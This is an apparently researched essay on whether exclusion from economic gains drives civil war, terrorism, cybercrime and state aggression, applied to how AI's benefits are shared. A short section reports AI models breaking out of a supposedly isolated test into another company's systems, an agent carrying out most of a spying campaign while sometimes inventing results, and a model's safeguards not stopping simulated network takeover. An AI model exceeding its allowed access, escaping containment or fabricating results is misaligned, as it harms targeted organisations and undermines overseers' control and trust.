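Political and economic exclusion differ, and Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch studied both in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011). Few countries publish incomes by ethnic group, so they laid maps of where each group lives over a map of economic output in 1990 and calculated output per head in each group's territory. They then compared each group's figure with the national average and looked for new conflicts between 1991 and 2005.

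The groups most likely to fight were those much poorer or much richer than average. In the former Yugoslavia, for example, the Albanians of Kosovo were much poorer than average, the Slovenes and Croats were richer, and all three groups came into conflict with the central government. By the study's main estimates, a group with either half or double the average output per head has about 2.3 times the odds of conflict of an average group. Political exclusion separately multiplies the odds by about 3.2.

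The economic estimate is less secure than the political one. It is based on 42 conflicts and depends on excluding groups of fewer than 500,000 people, for whom the maps are unreliable. If those groups are included, or the sample is extended back to 1946, a group with half or double the average output has only about 40 per cent higher odds of conflict. The effect appears in conflicts over territory but not in those over control of the central government.

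The finding about rich groups complicates the claim that exclusion from economic gains leads to violence. A rich region may fight because it resents paying for the rest of the country, or because it can afford to. So the evidence linking inequality to war also suggests that being left behind is only one way inequality can cause it.

Grievance and opportunity can also work together. *Political Exclusion, Oil, and Ethnic Armed Conflict* (Asal, Findley and colleagues, 2016) found that excluded groups with oil in their territory were more likely to enter armed conflict than excluded groups without it. Oil gives such a group something to fight over and perhaps a way to pay for the fighting. It may also add to the grievance if people see outsiders take the profits.

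### Did exclusion cause the wars, or wars the exclusion?

Rulers don't exclude groups at random. A president who fears a coup may remove from government the ethnic group most capable of staging one, in which case the danger comes before the exclusion. Statistical studies can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by recording each group's position before a conflict starts.

*Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) traced the sequence of events in 15 major civil wars since the end of the Cold War. Each involved rebels who represented an excluded ethnic group. In nine cases, exclusion came first, then organised demands for change, then war, as the grievance explanation predicts. In the other six, earlier fighting had produced the exclusion. This reverse causation would inflate any estimate that treats all exclusion as a cause of war.

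In the nine cases, grievance turned into war when governments either met the excluded group's demands with indiscriminate repression or mixed concessions and refusals so inconsistently that the group grew stronger but no more satisfied. Both responses were typical of states too weak to do anything better, so Fearon and Laitin's explanation also matters here. However, because all 15 cases ended in war, the study cannot show how often excluded groups organised and then settled peacefully.

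### Rain, coffee and oil

Economists have tried to avoid reverse causation by studying changes in income that rebels and governments could not have caused. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti used rainfall in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. Most people in these countries depended on farming without irrigation, so a dry year reduced national income. They estimated that a five-percentage-point drop in economic growth raised the likelihood of conflict the following year by about half.

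This became one of the best-known results in the field, but it has not held up well. Ciccone (2011) showed that it depended on measuring the change in rainfall from one year to the next. A large fall can mean that a normal year followed an unusually wet one, and Ciccone found that the result came from those earlier wet years. In newer data, conflict was unrelated to rainfall.

Rain may also affect violence without affecting income. Sarsons (2015) found that rainfall in India predicted riots just as well in districts downstream of irrigation dams, where incomes depended much less on the weather.

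Dube and Vargas (2013) provided a clearer test in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a study of Colombia's long war between the state, left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries. They compared nearly a thousand municipalities from 1988 to 2005, using changes in the prices of coffee and oil, the country's two largest exports.

Coffee and oil should have opposite effects because coffee needs many workers and oil needs few. Suppose an armed group can offer recruits the equivalent of $150 a month, and a coffee picker earns $200. The picker has no financial reason to join. If the coffee price collapses and wages fall to $120, the opportunity cost of joining (the wage the picker gives up) drops below the group's offer, and joining pays better than picking.

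Now suppose the oil price rises. The picker still earns $200, because oil companies hire few local people. But the municipality receives more oil revenue, and an armed group can steal or extort some of it. If the group can now offer $250, joining again pays better than picking, this time because there is more oil money to take. Dube and Vargas call this the rapacity effect.

Violence followed this pattern. Coffee prices fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003, and violence rose more in coffee-growing municipalities than elsewhere, with about 14 per cent more casualties in the average one. Wages and working hours fell there too, as the opportunity-cost explanation requires. When oil prices rose, paramilitary attacks increased in oil-producing municipalities, as did local government revenue and kidnappings of politicians and other leaders. Similarly, for other exports, violence fell when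 the prices of labour-intensive crops rose, and increased when coal and gold prices rose.

Colombia was already at war throughout the period, so Dube and Vargas show what makes a war more or less violent, not what starts one. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) examined both questions using export prices for developing countries over five decades. Price shocks had no effect on whether a new conflict began, even when the shocks were large and the country was at high risk. In countries already at war, higher export prices had a weak effect, making the fighting shorter and less deadly. Collier and Hoeffler had also found, in a little-noticed check, that changes in export prices did not predict new wars.

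One plausible reason is that an existing armed group can recruit unemployed young men as soon as wages fall, while people without an organisation first have to build one, find weapons and avoid arrest. Few manage this before prices recover. An income shock may therefore add fighters to an existing war without being able to start one.

Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021) pooled 46 natural experiments of this kind in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* On average, price changes had no effect on the likelihood of conflict, but this average combined opposite effects, much as in Colombia. Higher prices for labour-intensive crops reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people can dig up and carry away by hand increased it.

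McGuirk and Burke (2020), in *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, found that when world food prices rose, battles over territory became less common in food-producing areas, but violence aimed at seizing food and other goods became more common. Farmers earned more, which gave them more reason to stay on their land, while people who had to buy their food became poorer and had more reason to steal it.

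### What happened when governments shared income

The claim about AI also implies that inclusion will reduce violence. Development programmes test this more directly than prices do, because governments design them to spread income.

Aid to poor areas can increase violence, as it did in the Philippines. A large community development programme there paid for roads, schools and other local projects, and was open only to the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province. In *Aid Under Fire*, Crost, Felter and Johnston (2014) compared municipalities that only just qualified with otherwise very similar ones that only just missed out. Those that qualified suffered far more deaths from conflict. Most of the increase came from insurgent attacks during the preparatory stage, before most of the money had arrived. Crost and his colleagues conclude that the insurgents attacked because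 they expected the programme to succeed and weaken their local support.

The same three researchers later studied a Philippine programme that paid cash directly to poor families in villages chosen at random for an evaluation. This time, both conflict and insurgent influence fell. One possible explanation is that insurgents can attack a road project's public meetings, building sites and officials, but can't easily disrupt payments to thousands of separate households. If so, whether a programme reduces or provokes violence can depend on how it delivers income.

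From 2006, India's rural employment scheme offered every rural household up to 100 days of paid work a year. In eastern and central India, where Maoist insurgents were active, poor monsoons had regularly led to more violence. Fetzer (2020), in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, found that the scheme largely ended this pattern. People whose crops failed could now earn a wage from the state.

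However, Khanna and Zimmermann (2017) found that Maoist violence increased soon after the same scheme began, apparently because villagers gave the police more help and the police went after the insurgents. Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur (2017) found that the scheme reduced violence over the longer run, but mainly in states able to run it properly. Both findings can be true, since a government that wins over the population may face more fighting at first and less later.

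In an experiment in Liberia, Blattman and Annan (2016) studied about a thousand men, many of them former fighters, in a programme that provided farm training and supplies. The programme increased the men's farm work, reduced the hours they spent on illegal activities, and lowered their interest in fighting as mercenaries in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire. The men who cut back most on illegal and mercenary activity were those who had not received all their supplies and expected a cash payment later instead. Unlike money already received, a future payment gives people something they could lose by what they do next. GovAI's proposal to promise trailing states a share of AI's profits relies on similar reasoning, though a government is far harder to hold to a bargain than one of these men.

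### How far the evidence applies to AI

If the relationship Fearon and Laitin found between income and war is causal, it allows rough estimates of how AI's gains would affect the risk of war. The 4 per cent that the International Monetary Fund thinks AI could add to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy would reduce a typical country's odds of a new civil war by only about 3 per cent. The World Bank's forecast of a century's worth of development is far more hopeful. If that meant a fourfold rise in income, the odds would fall by about two-thirds.

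Higher incomes reduce rebellion partly because a rebellion needs many recruits. Suppose it needs 2,000 fighters and 2,500 men are willing. If better jobs persuade 30 per cent of those men not to join, only 1,750 remain and the rebellion fails. But if one person with a capable AI system can do serious harm, the remaining 1,750 are still far more than enough. Evidence from civil wars is therefore more relevant to misuse that needs a large workforce, such as an organised fraud operation, than to attacks by individuals.

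The finding about political exclusion is harder to apply to AI. Excluded ethnic groups lived under the government that excluded them and could hope to overthrow it or break away. A country without access to American AI has no world government to take over, and it could not realistically obtain chips by going to war with the United States. The difference between losing something and never having had it may still matter. If governments react as ethnic groups did, withdrawing access that a country already relies on would cause more hostility than never granting it. The political results also suggest, by analogy, that the say in governance that ministers asked for at the UN in September 2026 may matter at least as much as income, but nobody has tested this.

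Civil war research offers almost no evidence on reckless development. Building a frontier model requires chips, engineers and a great deal of money, whereas a guerrilla army can fight with rifles and a few hundred men. Officials and executives decide how much safety work to do on a frontier model, and their choices do not depend on the prices of commodities such as coffee.

The studies apply most directly to conflict inside poor countries that receive AI income. Data centres, like oil wells, earn a lot of money with few workers. If a weak state received its share of AI's profits as one large payment to the treasury, armed groups might fight over it as they fought over oil revenue in Colombia. Money paid as wages to many people, or directly to households, would be harder to seize and would give potential recruits more to lose.

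## Terrorism and cybercrime: do excluded people turn to attack?

Serious misuse of AI may take only a few capable people, so the best comparison is with terrorists and cybercriminals, who also act alone or in small groups. Poverty does not predict well who joins them. Skilled people with blocked careers are found among them more often than one would expect, though there is less evidence for this.

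### Terrorists are rarely the poorest

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, politicians including George W. Bush and Al Gore called for more aid and education to help end terrorism. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, Krueger and Malečková (2003) tested the reasoning behind these calls. Their evidence included the biographies of 129 fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, who died between 1982 and 1994.

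About 28 per cent of the fighters were poor, compared with 33 per cent of Lebanese people of similar age. More of the fighters had attended secondary school or university (47 per cent, against 38 per cent of the population). The difference in poverty is not statistically significant, partly because only 50 biographies had enough detail to show whether the man was poor. Many of the men also died attacking military posts, which some people would not call terrorism. Still, if poverty were the main cause, the fighters should have been clearly poorer than other Lebanese people of similar age.

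Other groups looked similar. Palestinian suicide bombers were less likely to be poor than other Palestinians, and more likely to have gone to college. The Jewish Underground, which attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s, included teachers, engineers, a chemist and a combat pilot. In a December 2001 poll in the West Bank and Gaza, support for armed attacks on Israeli targets was 74 per cent among unemployed people, 87 per cent among merchants, farmers and professionals, and 90 per cent among students. The second Palestinian uprising had begun in September 2000, after several years of sharply falling unemployment.

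Well-off people might still become terrorists because their compatriots are poor. To check this, Krueger and Malečková counted the international attacks that citizens of each country carried out between 1997 and 2002. After adjusting for population, they found that citizens of the poorest quarter of countries carried out about twice as many attacks as citizens of the richest quarter. But poor countries tend to have fewer civil liberties, and when Krueger and Malečková adjusted for that too, income made no clear difference. At a given income, citizens of countries with extensive civil liberties carried out roughly 80 per cent fewer attacks than citizens of countries with few.

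Most terrorism is domestic. One database lists 1,536 domestic attacks in 2003 and 240 international ones. Abadie (2004), in *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism*, therefore used a risk-rating firm's terrorism-risk scores for 186 countries, which covered both kinds. Poorer countries had higher scores, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when he accounted for political freedom, linguistic divisions and geography. The risk was highest in countries with an intermediate level of political freedom and lower in both the freest countries and the harshest dictatorships.

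Terrorism can also make a country poorer, which would exaggerate any effect of poverty. Abadie tried to avoid this problem by using only the differences in income that come from a country's distance from the sea, on the assumption that this distance doesn't itself cause terrorism. He again found no significant effect of income, but the estimate is imprecise because distance from the sea predicted income only weakly in his data.

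Both studies could understate the role of poverty. If poverty makes governments more repressive, and repression leads to terrorism, then comparing equally free countries leaves out that part of poverty's effect. But in that case money would reduce terrorism only if it also led to more freedom. In civil war research, too, exclusion from political power predicts rebellion better than low income does.

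### Skilled people without good jobs

A weak economy may affect who carries out attacks even if it doesn't affect how many there are. *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2012) studied 157 Palestinians who carried out or attempted suicide attacks between 2000 and 2006, and matched each attacker to economic conditions in their home district during the previous three months.

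Districts with high unemployment did not produce more attacks, but their attackers were older, better educated and more experienced. An extra percentage point of unemployment raised the probability that an attacker had some university education by about 1.4 points, from an average of 20 per cent. Attackers from high-unemployment districts were also more likely to target large cities, though casualties did not consistently rise with unemployment.

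The explanation is that armed groups had more volunteers than they could use. Suppose a group can mount ten attacks a year and has 50 volunteers, two of them graduates. A recession leaves more graduates out of work, and the group has 80 volunteers, eight of them graduates. It still mounts ten attacks, but graduates can carry out eight of them instead of two.

This may not hold for AI. In the example, the number of attacks stays at ten because the group can't organise more than that. Someone who can do serious harm alone with an AI system doesn't need a group to accept them, so a recession could increase the number of attacks as well as the skill of the attackers. Known terrorists may also be better educated than the people who wanted to join, because recruiters turned away less educated applicants. For both reasons, research on terrorism could understate how much poor prospects will matter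 for AI misuse, but nobody has tested this.

For *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009), Gambetta and Hertog collected the names of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world and found the degree subjects of 178. Of these, 78 (44 per cent) were engineers, while only about 18 per cent of male students in their home countries studied engineering.

Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that armed groups recruit engineers for their technical skills. Recruiters seemed to care more about personal trust, and many of the engineers in Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, held management posts.

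They think blocked careers are part of the explanation. Engineering was among the most prestigious and selective degrees in the Middle East, and governments told students that they would modernise their countries. After the oil price collapsed in the 1980s, there were too few good jobs, and connections often counted for more than merit. Graduates felt deprived relative to what they had been led to expect, even though they were still better off than most of their compatriots.

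Engineers in Saudi Arabia had little trouble finding work, and only two of the 20 Saudi militants with a known degree subject were engineers. At the main sample's rate of 44 per cent, there would have been about nine. The numbers are small and Saudi Arabia differs from its neighbours in other ways, but the blocked-careers explanation predicts this result.

Poor career prospects can't be the whole explanation. Doctors and scientists in the same countries faced similar frustrations, but more often joined peaceful Islamist movements. Among militants living in the West, where graduates had better prospects, 13 of the 22 with a known degree subject were engineers. Gambetta and Hertog suggest that engineering attracts more people who like order and clear answers, and that radical Islamism appeals more to such people. In their 2016 book, *Engineers of jihad*, they report that engineers are absent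 from the violent far left, where social science and humanities students are prominent.

A blocked career is also a weak predictor of joining a violent group, since only a tiny fraction of frustrated engineers ever do. But it is a better predictor than poverty, which suggests that a trained programmer who can't find suitable work is more likely to misuse AI than someone without electricity. Most plans to share AI's gains focus on poor people, who need the help more but were probably never going to attack anyone. AI could also produce more frustrated programmers, in rich countries as well as poor ones, if it takes over the work that junior programmers do.

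### Where cybercriminals live

Cybercriminals hide their locations, so technical records of attacks often show where their rented or hijacked computers are rather than where the criminals are. *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a 2021 survey of 92 investigators with at least five years' experience of tracking cybercriminals. For each of five types of cybercrime, they named up to five countries where the most significant offenders lived, and rated those offenders from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill.

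A country's score for each type of crime is its average rating times the share of experts who named it, times ten. If half the experts named a country and gave it an average rating of 8, it would score 40 out of 100 (8 × 0.5 × 10). The overall score combines the five types of crime in a similar way.

| Rank | Country | Overall score | Type of crime with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia | 58.4 | Technical products and services |
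| 2 | Ukraine | 36.4 | Technical products and services |
| 3 | China | 27.9 | Technical products and services |
| 4 | United States | 25.0 | Data and identity theft |
| 5 | Nigeria | 21.3 | Scams |
| 6 | Romania | 14.8 | Data and identity theft |
| 7 | North Korea | 10.6 | Attacks and extortion |
| 8 | United Kingdom | 9.0 | Cashing out and money laundering |
| 9 | Brazil | 8.9 | Technical products and services |
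| 10 | India | 6.1 | Scams |

Poverty doesn't explain this ranking. The United States and the United Kingdom are in the top ten. None of the countries the UN classes as least developed is in the top fifteen, although more than a billion people live in them. Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo each have around 100 million people and are much poorer than Romania, which has about 19 million and ranks sixth.

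Exclusion from American chatbots doesn't explain it either, because the survey took place before ChatGPT existed. Russia, China and North Korea's lack of official access to them came later.

Jonathan Lusthaus, one of the index's creators, offers a better explanation in *Industry of Anonymity* (2018), which draws on seven years of interviews with police officers, security specialists and former cybercriminals in about twenty countries. He argues that Eastern Europe became a centre of cybercrime partly because its schools and universities trained more skilled programmers than lawful companies could hire at good wages. A programmer there therefore gave up less by turning to crime than one in California. Corruption and weak policing also made crime less risky. In a Romanian town known for online fraud, Lusthaus and the sociologist Federico Varese found that many fraudsters knew one another in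 person and that corrupt officials protected some of them.

A shortage of lawful jobs explains the cybercrime of the 1990s better than that of 2021. By 2021 Ukraine and Belarus had thriving software export industries, but the experts still ranked them second and twelfth. Perhaps the contacts, reputations and illegal markets that developed when jobs were scarce outlasted the shortage. If so, a country that gains good jobs late may keep much of the crime that earlier jobs might have prevented.

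The index also has weaknesses. It reflects what investigators believe, and they may name countries because of a bad reputation. Of the 92 experts, 39 were from Europe and 27 from North America, but only eight were from Africa and three from South America. The scores are not adjusted for population. But Bruce and her colleagues found only a slight tendency for experts to rate their own countries higher, and the index's top countries match those in detailed case studies.

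### What happens when people's prospects improve

Experiments can show whether better prospects change behaviour, because researchers choose at random who gets help. Blattman and Annan's trial in Liberia is especially relevant because it involved men whom many people considered dangerous. *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, describes the trial in detail.

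The trial included 1,123 men, more than 70 per cent of them former fighters. Nearly half earned part of their income illegally, through unlicensed mining, logging or rubber tapping. Blattman and Annan offered 640 of the men, chosen at random, several months of residential farm training with counselling and literacy lessons, followed by about $125 worth of tools and supplies. The programme cost about $1,275 per person.

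Fourteen months later, Blattman and Annan compared these men with those who had received no offer:

| Outcome | Without the offer | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of farm work a week | About 12 | 26% more |
| Hours of illegal mining, logging or tapping a week | Almost 16 | 18% fewer |
| Whether the man did any illegal work | Nearly half did before the trial | No effect |
| Steps towards joining the war in Côte d'Ivoire | About 1 of 12 possible steps | About 20% fewer |

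The men moved about three hours a week from illegal work to farming, but few, if any, gave up illegal work altogether. They were also 40 per cent less likely to say they would fight in Côte d'Ivoire for $1,000. Their attitudes to violence and democracy did not change, so the programme seems to have worked by giving them something better to do with their time.

About a third of the men who completed the training were still waiting for a cash payment in place of some supplies. They cut the hours they spent on illegal activities by 32 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the men who had received everything. J-PAL suggests that the waiting men stayed in their villages to avoid missing the money. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because a supply problem determined who had to wait.

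Two other trials suggest that income is only part of what matters. *Reducing Crime and Violence* (Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan, 2017) reports a trial with 999 young men in Monrovia, Liberia, many of them thieves or drug dealers. A $200 grant by itself had no lasting effect on crime, but the same grant after eight weeks of group therapy cut crime substantially for at least a year. In Chicago, Heller (2014) found that teenagers with an eight-week summer job had 43 per cent fewer arrests for violent crime over 16 months. Most of that fall came after the job had ended, so the wage alone can't explain it. Arrests for other crimes did not clearly fall.

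These results are good for communities, because less crime by each person adds up to much less crime overall. But they offer less protection against a rare, very harmful act. A man who spends three fewer hours a week on illegal mining does less damage, but he would still be dangerous if he were spending his remaining 13 hours on something catastrophic. None of the trials involved people with a programmer's technical skills, and a skilled hacker may need a far better offer than farm tools or a summer job.

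### Who misuses AI

The clearest recent evidence comes from people whom AI companies and police have caught. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes it as the first publicly reported, largely autonomous cyberattack conducted at scale outside a laboratory. Anthropic's coding agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government bodies. The attackers broke into a few of them, but had to check the agent's work because it sometimes invented results.

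Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, so the group belonged to an excluded country. But Chinese state hacking is much older than AI chatbots. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014. The group wanted information from its targets, and wider access to Claude would not have made that information less valuable.

Other cases come from the companies' threat reports, which describe accounts they have banned. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) covers a criminal who extorted money from at least 17 organisations, and a person in Britain who sold ransomware they apparently could not have built without AI. It also covers North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies, and whose wages went to their government. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten operations. Four probably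 originated in China, and others had links to Russia and Iran. One was a scam that probably operated from Cambodia.

Companies' reports rarely include people who attack out of ideology or personal grievance, but US investigators have described two. In January 2025 a serving American soldier who was angry about the state of the country blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had used ChatGPT to prepare. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He believed that people should not be born, and federal investigators said he had consulted an AI chat program.

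| Case | Main motive | Was the actor excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on about thirty organisations | State orders | Yes, from Claude, though China has its own advanced models |
| Operations linked to China, Russia and Iran | Mostly state or political aims | Yes, from ChatGPT |
| North Korean remote workers | Income for the state | Yes, from American AI and most lawful trade |
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations | Profit | Unknown |
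| Ransomware seller in Britain | Profit | Not from AI systems; job history unknown |
| Scam probably run from Cambodia | Profit | Not from ChatGPT; many people there are poor |
| Las Vegas explosion | Grievance | No |
| Palm Springs bombing | Ideology | Not from AI systems; job history unknown |

People from excluded countries are common in this list, but mainly because their governments direct or tolerate spying, propaganda and fraud, as they did before AI chatbots existed. This again suggests that misuse leads to exclusion, rather than exclusion to misuse. Companies also look hardest for activity by hostile states, which inflates those states' share of the known cases. There is no evidence in any of the eight cases that anyone acted because they resented exclusion from AI.

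The soldier in Las Vegas had a secure job. Lawful income could plausibly matter in the three cases where private profit was the main motive, but the reports give no job histories, so we can't tell whether those criminals were frustrated programmers or people who already had good careers.

Exclusion also failed to keep the Chinese, Russian and Iranian users off AI systems that were officially unavailable to them. In the campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed, AI mainly helped attackers exploit familiar security weaknesses faster and at lower cost.

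Gomes argues that restrictions push people towards unmonitored tools, but criminals everywhere have a reason to avoid monitoring. A fraudster in London can legally open a ChatGPT account and may still prefer a downloaded model that no company can monitor. To show that restrictions increased misuse, researchers would need to find people who turned to unmonitored models because they could not get monitored ones, and then did harm they would not otherwise have done.

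Open-weight models are also becoming more capable. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. It took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. A group that can't get the best American systems therefore has a weaker but still useful tool.

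Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved nobody who was excluded from AI's gains. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test that OpenAI believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the models' safeguards and failed to contain the models. OpenAI may have been hurrying to stay ahead of its rivals, but it has more access to AI's gains than almost any other developer.

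## Economic sanctions: Japan in 1941 and North Korea since 2006

Unlike fraudsters and lone bombers, governments can respond to exclusion with armies and weapons programmes. The best-studied way of excluding a state is economic sanctions, which are restrictions on trade and finance that governments impose to change another government's behaviour or to weaken it. In two famous cases that seem to show that sanctions make states more dangerous, the states were already behaving dangerously when the sanctions began. Japan attacked the United States less than five months after losing its oil supply, and North Korea has built nuclear weapons and stolen billions of dollars while under some of the tightest sanctions in the world.

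### Japan's path to war

Japan had almost no oil of its own and in the late 1930s bought about 80 per cent of its supply from the United States. American governments objected to Japan's conquests for ten years before cutting off the oil.

| Date | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1931–32 | Seizes Manchuria, in north-east China | Refuses to recognise the conquest, but keeps trading |
| July 1937 | Begins full-scale war in China | Keeps selling oil and scrap metal |
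| July 1939 | Continues the war | Gives notice that it will end the two countries' trade treaty |
| July–September 1940 | Moves troops into northern French Indochina and allies with Germany and Italy | Restricts aviation fuel, then scrap iron and steel |
| July 1941 | Moves troops into southern Indochina | Freezes Japanese assets, and oil sales stop |

The cut-off may have gone further than President Roosevelt intended. After the freeze of 26 July 1941, Japan needed an American licence to pay for anything from its dollar accounts. Roosevelt seems to have expected officials to license some oil, but a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department would not release the money. Britain and the Dutch East Indies, the main oil producer within Japan's reach, also froze Japanese assets.

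A week before the freeze, the US Navy's war planners had warned against an oil embargo. They expected Japan to respond with an early attack on British Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, which could draw the United States into the war.

Japan had stored enough oil for about two years, or less if it fought a major war. Its naval chief, Nagano Osami, complained that the fleet was burning 400 tons an hour. On 6 September the government decided to prepare for war in case talks with Washington made no progress by early October, a deadline it later moved to the end of November. The prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, wanted to meet Roosevelt and make concessions, but the army minister, Tojo Hideki, refused to withdraw troops from China. Konoe resigned in October, and Tojo replaced him.

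Records of these meetings, translated in Nobutaka Ike's *Japan's Decision for War* (1967), show that Japan's leaders planned to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, fortify the western Pacific and hold out until the Americans got tired of fighting. They did not expect to conquer the United States, whose economy was more than five times as large as theirs. On 5 November Tojo warned that the armed forces would have no oil in two years. War was a gamble, but the leaders thought that if they waited, they would lose the ability to fight and have to accept whatever terms the United States set.

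Later that month Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil and an end to American help for China. American officials drafted a three-month truce that would have given Japan some oil, but dropped the draft. On 26 November they proposed a settlement that required Japan to withdraw from all of China and Indochina. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Malaya and the Philippines on 7 and 8 December.

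### Why expected trade may matter more than present trade

*Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder, 2015) summarizes the two traditional positions in international relations on whether trade prevents war. Liberals think trade promotes peace because war would interrupt it. Realists think a state that depends on trade is vulnerable and may use force to take the resources it needs.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that each side is right under different conditions. According to his trade expectations theory, a state that depends on trade has good reason to stay peaceful while it expects the trade to continue. If it expects others to cut it off, its dependence gives it a reason to fight before it grows weaker.

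The following formula is a simplified version of this reasoning:

**expected value of trade = p × gain if trade stays open − (1 − p) × loss if others cut it off**

Here *p* is the government's own estimate of the chance that trade will stay open. Suppose that, for a heavily dependent state, open trade is worth 100, losing it is worth −60, and war is worth −20 on balance. Peace looks better than war only when *p* is above 25 per cent, because at exactly 25 per cent peace is worth 25 − 45 = −20, the same as war. A state that barely trades, with 10 to gain from open trade and 5 to lose from a cut-off, does better at peace whatever it expects, because even a complete cut-off would hurt it less than war.

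The theory therefore predicts that exclusion is most dangerous when a state loses something it already relies on, and much less dangerous when the state has never had much access. Civil wars follow a similar pattern. Ethnic groups that had recently lost power were much more likely to rebel than groups that simply lacked it.

Japan in late 1941 fits the theory well, because it was extremely dependent on American oil and its leaders had almost stopped expecting to buy it again. Copeland thinks they had begun to grow more pessimistic about trade in the early 1930s, when the United States and the British Empire raised tariffs during the Depression.

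Scholars in a roundtable at H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on diplomatic history and security, discussed the book as a challenge to both older theories. But expectations are hard to measure. Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that such work does not explain which objective features of the international system produce a government's expectations. Without that explanation, a historian who knows that a war happened can usually find some official who was pessimistic about trade.

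### Did the embargo cause the war?

The obvious objection to Copeland is that Japan started expanding long before the embargo. By July 1941 it had occupied Manchuria for almost ten years and had been fighting across China for four. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, its leaders agreed to advance into southern Indochina even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Admiral Yamamoto had begun planning an attack on Pearl Harbor in January. On this view, Japan's expansion caused its exclusion, and Japan could have ended the exclusion by stopping.

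Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces Japan's expansion back to army officers who studied Germany's defeat in the First World War. They blamed the defeat partly on the Allied blockade and concluded that Japan had to control its own supplies of coal, iron and oil. Seizing Manchuria was a step towards that. But each conquest made Japan more dependent on imports to fight the next one, and gave its suppliers another reason to stop selling to it.

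Barnhart's account partly supports Copeland, since the officers feared exclusion. But they feared it even while American companies were selling Japan nearly everything it wanted, so open trade did not reassure them. Trade also gave Japan the means to fight. American oil fuelled the aircraft that bombed Chinese cities from 1937, and continued sales in 1941 would have kept those aircraft supplied with fuel.

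The embargo does explain the timing of the attack on the United States. Japan's leaders argued about fuel at meeting after meeting, and the American navy had predicted the response, which is stronger evidence than an explanation made up afterwards. But Japan also had a naval reason to hurry. Congress had voted in 1940 for a huge expansion of the American fleet, and Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 per cent of the size of America's in 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944. Some of Japan's leaders might have wanted to fight early even if they had had plenty of oil.

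Japan was already aggressive before the sanctions, but exclusion made it more dangerous to the countries that excluded it and probably brought forward a war that might otherwise have come later or not at all.

### Sanctions on North Korea

North Korea conducted its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and five days later the UN Security Council barred countries from selling it heavy weapons, luxury goods or anything useful for its nuclear and missile programmes. The Council added sanctions after the tests of 2009 and 2013. These measures did limited damage to ordinary trade, most of which was with China.

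That changed in 2016 and 2017, when North Korea conducted three more nuclear tests and launched missiles that could probably reach the United States. The Council banned its exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. It also told other countries to send North Korean workers home by December 2019. According to KOTRA, South Korea's trade agency, North Korea's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018.

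In February 2019 North Korean leader Kim Jong Un offered to close his main nuclear site if the United States agreed to lift most of the sanctions from those two years. The offer suggests that the sanctions were hurting North Korea. President Trump wanted a larger concession, the talks collapsed, and the weapons programme continued.

The sanctions have also become harder to enforce. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, now monitor them through the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The team's report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) describes North Korean labourers still working in China, other parts of Asia, Russia and Africa nearly seven years after the deadline to send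 them home.

### Stolen cryptocurrency and remote jobs

North Korea has replaced some of its lost export income with theft. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on or about 21 February 2025. The FBI calls the operation TraderTraitor. The Bybit theft was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until 29 October 2026, when thieves took $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's biggest exchange. They took most of it in about 20 minutes, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. The FBI also attributed the Binance theft to TraderTraitor.

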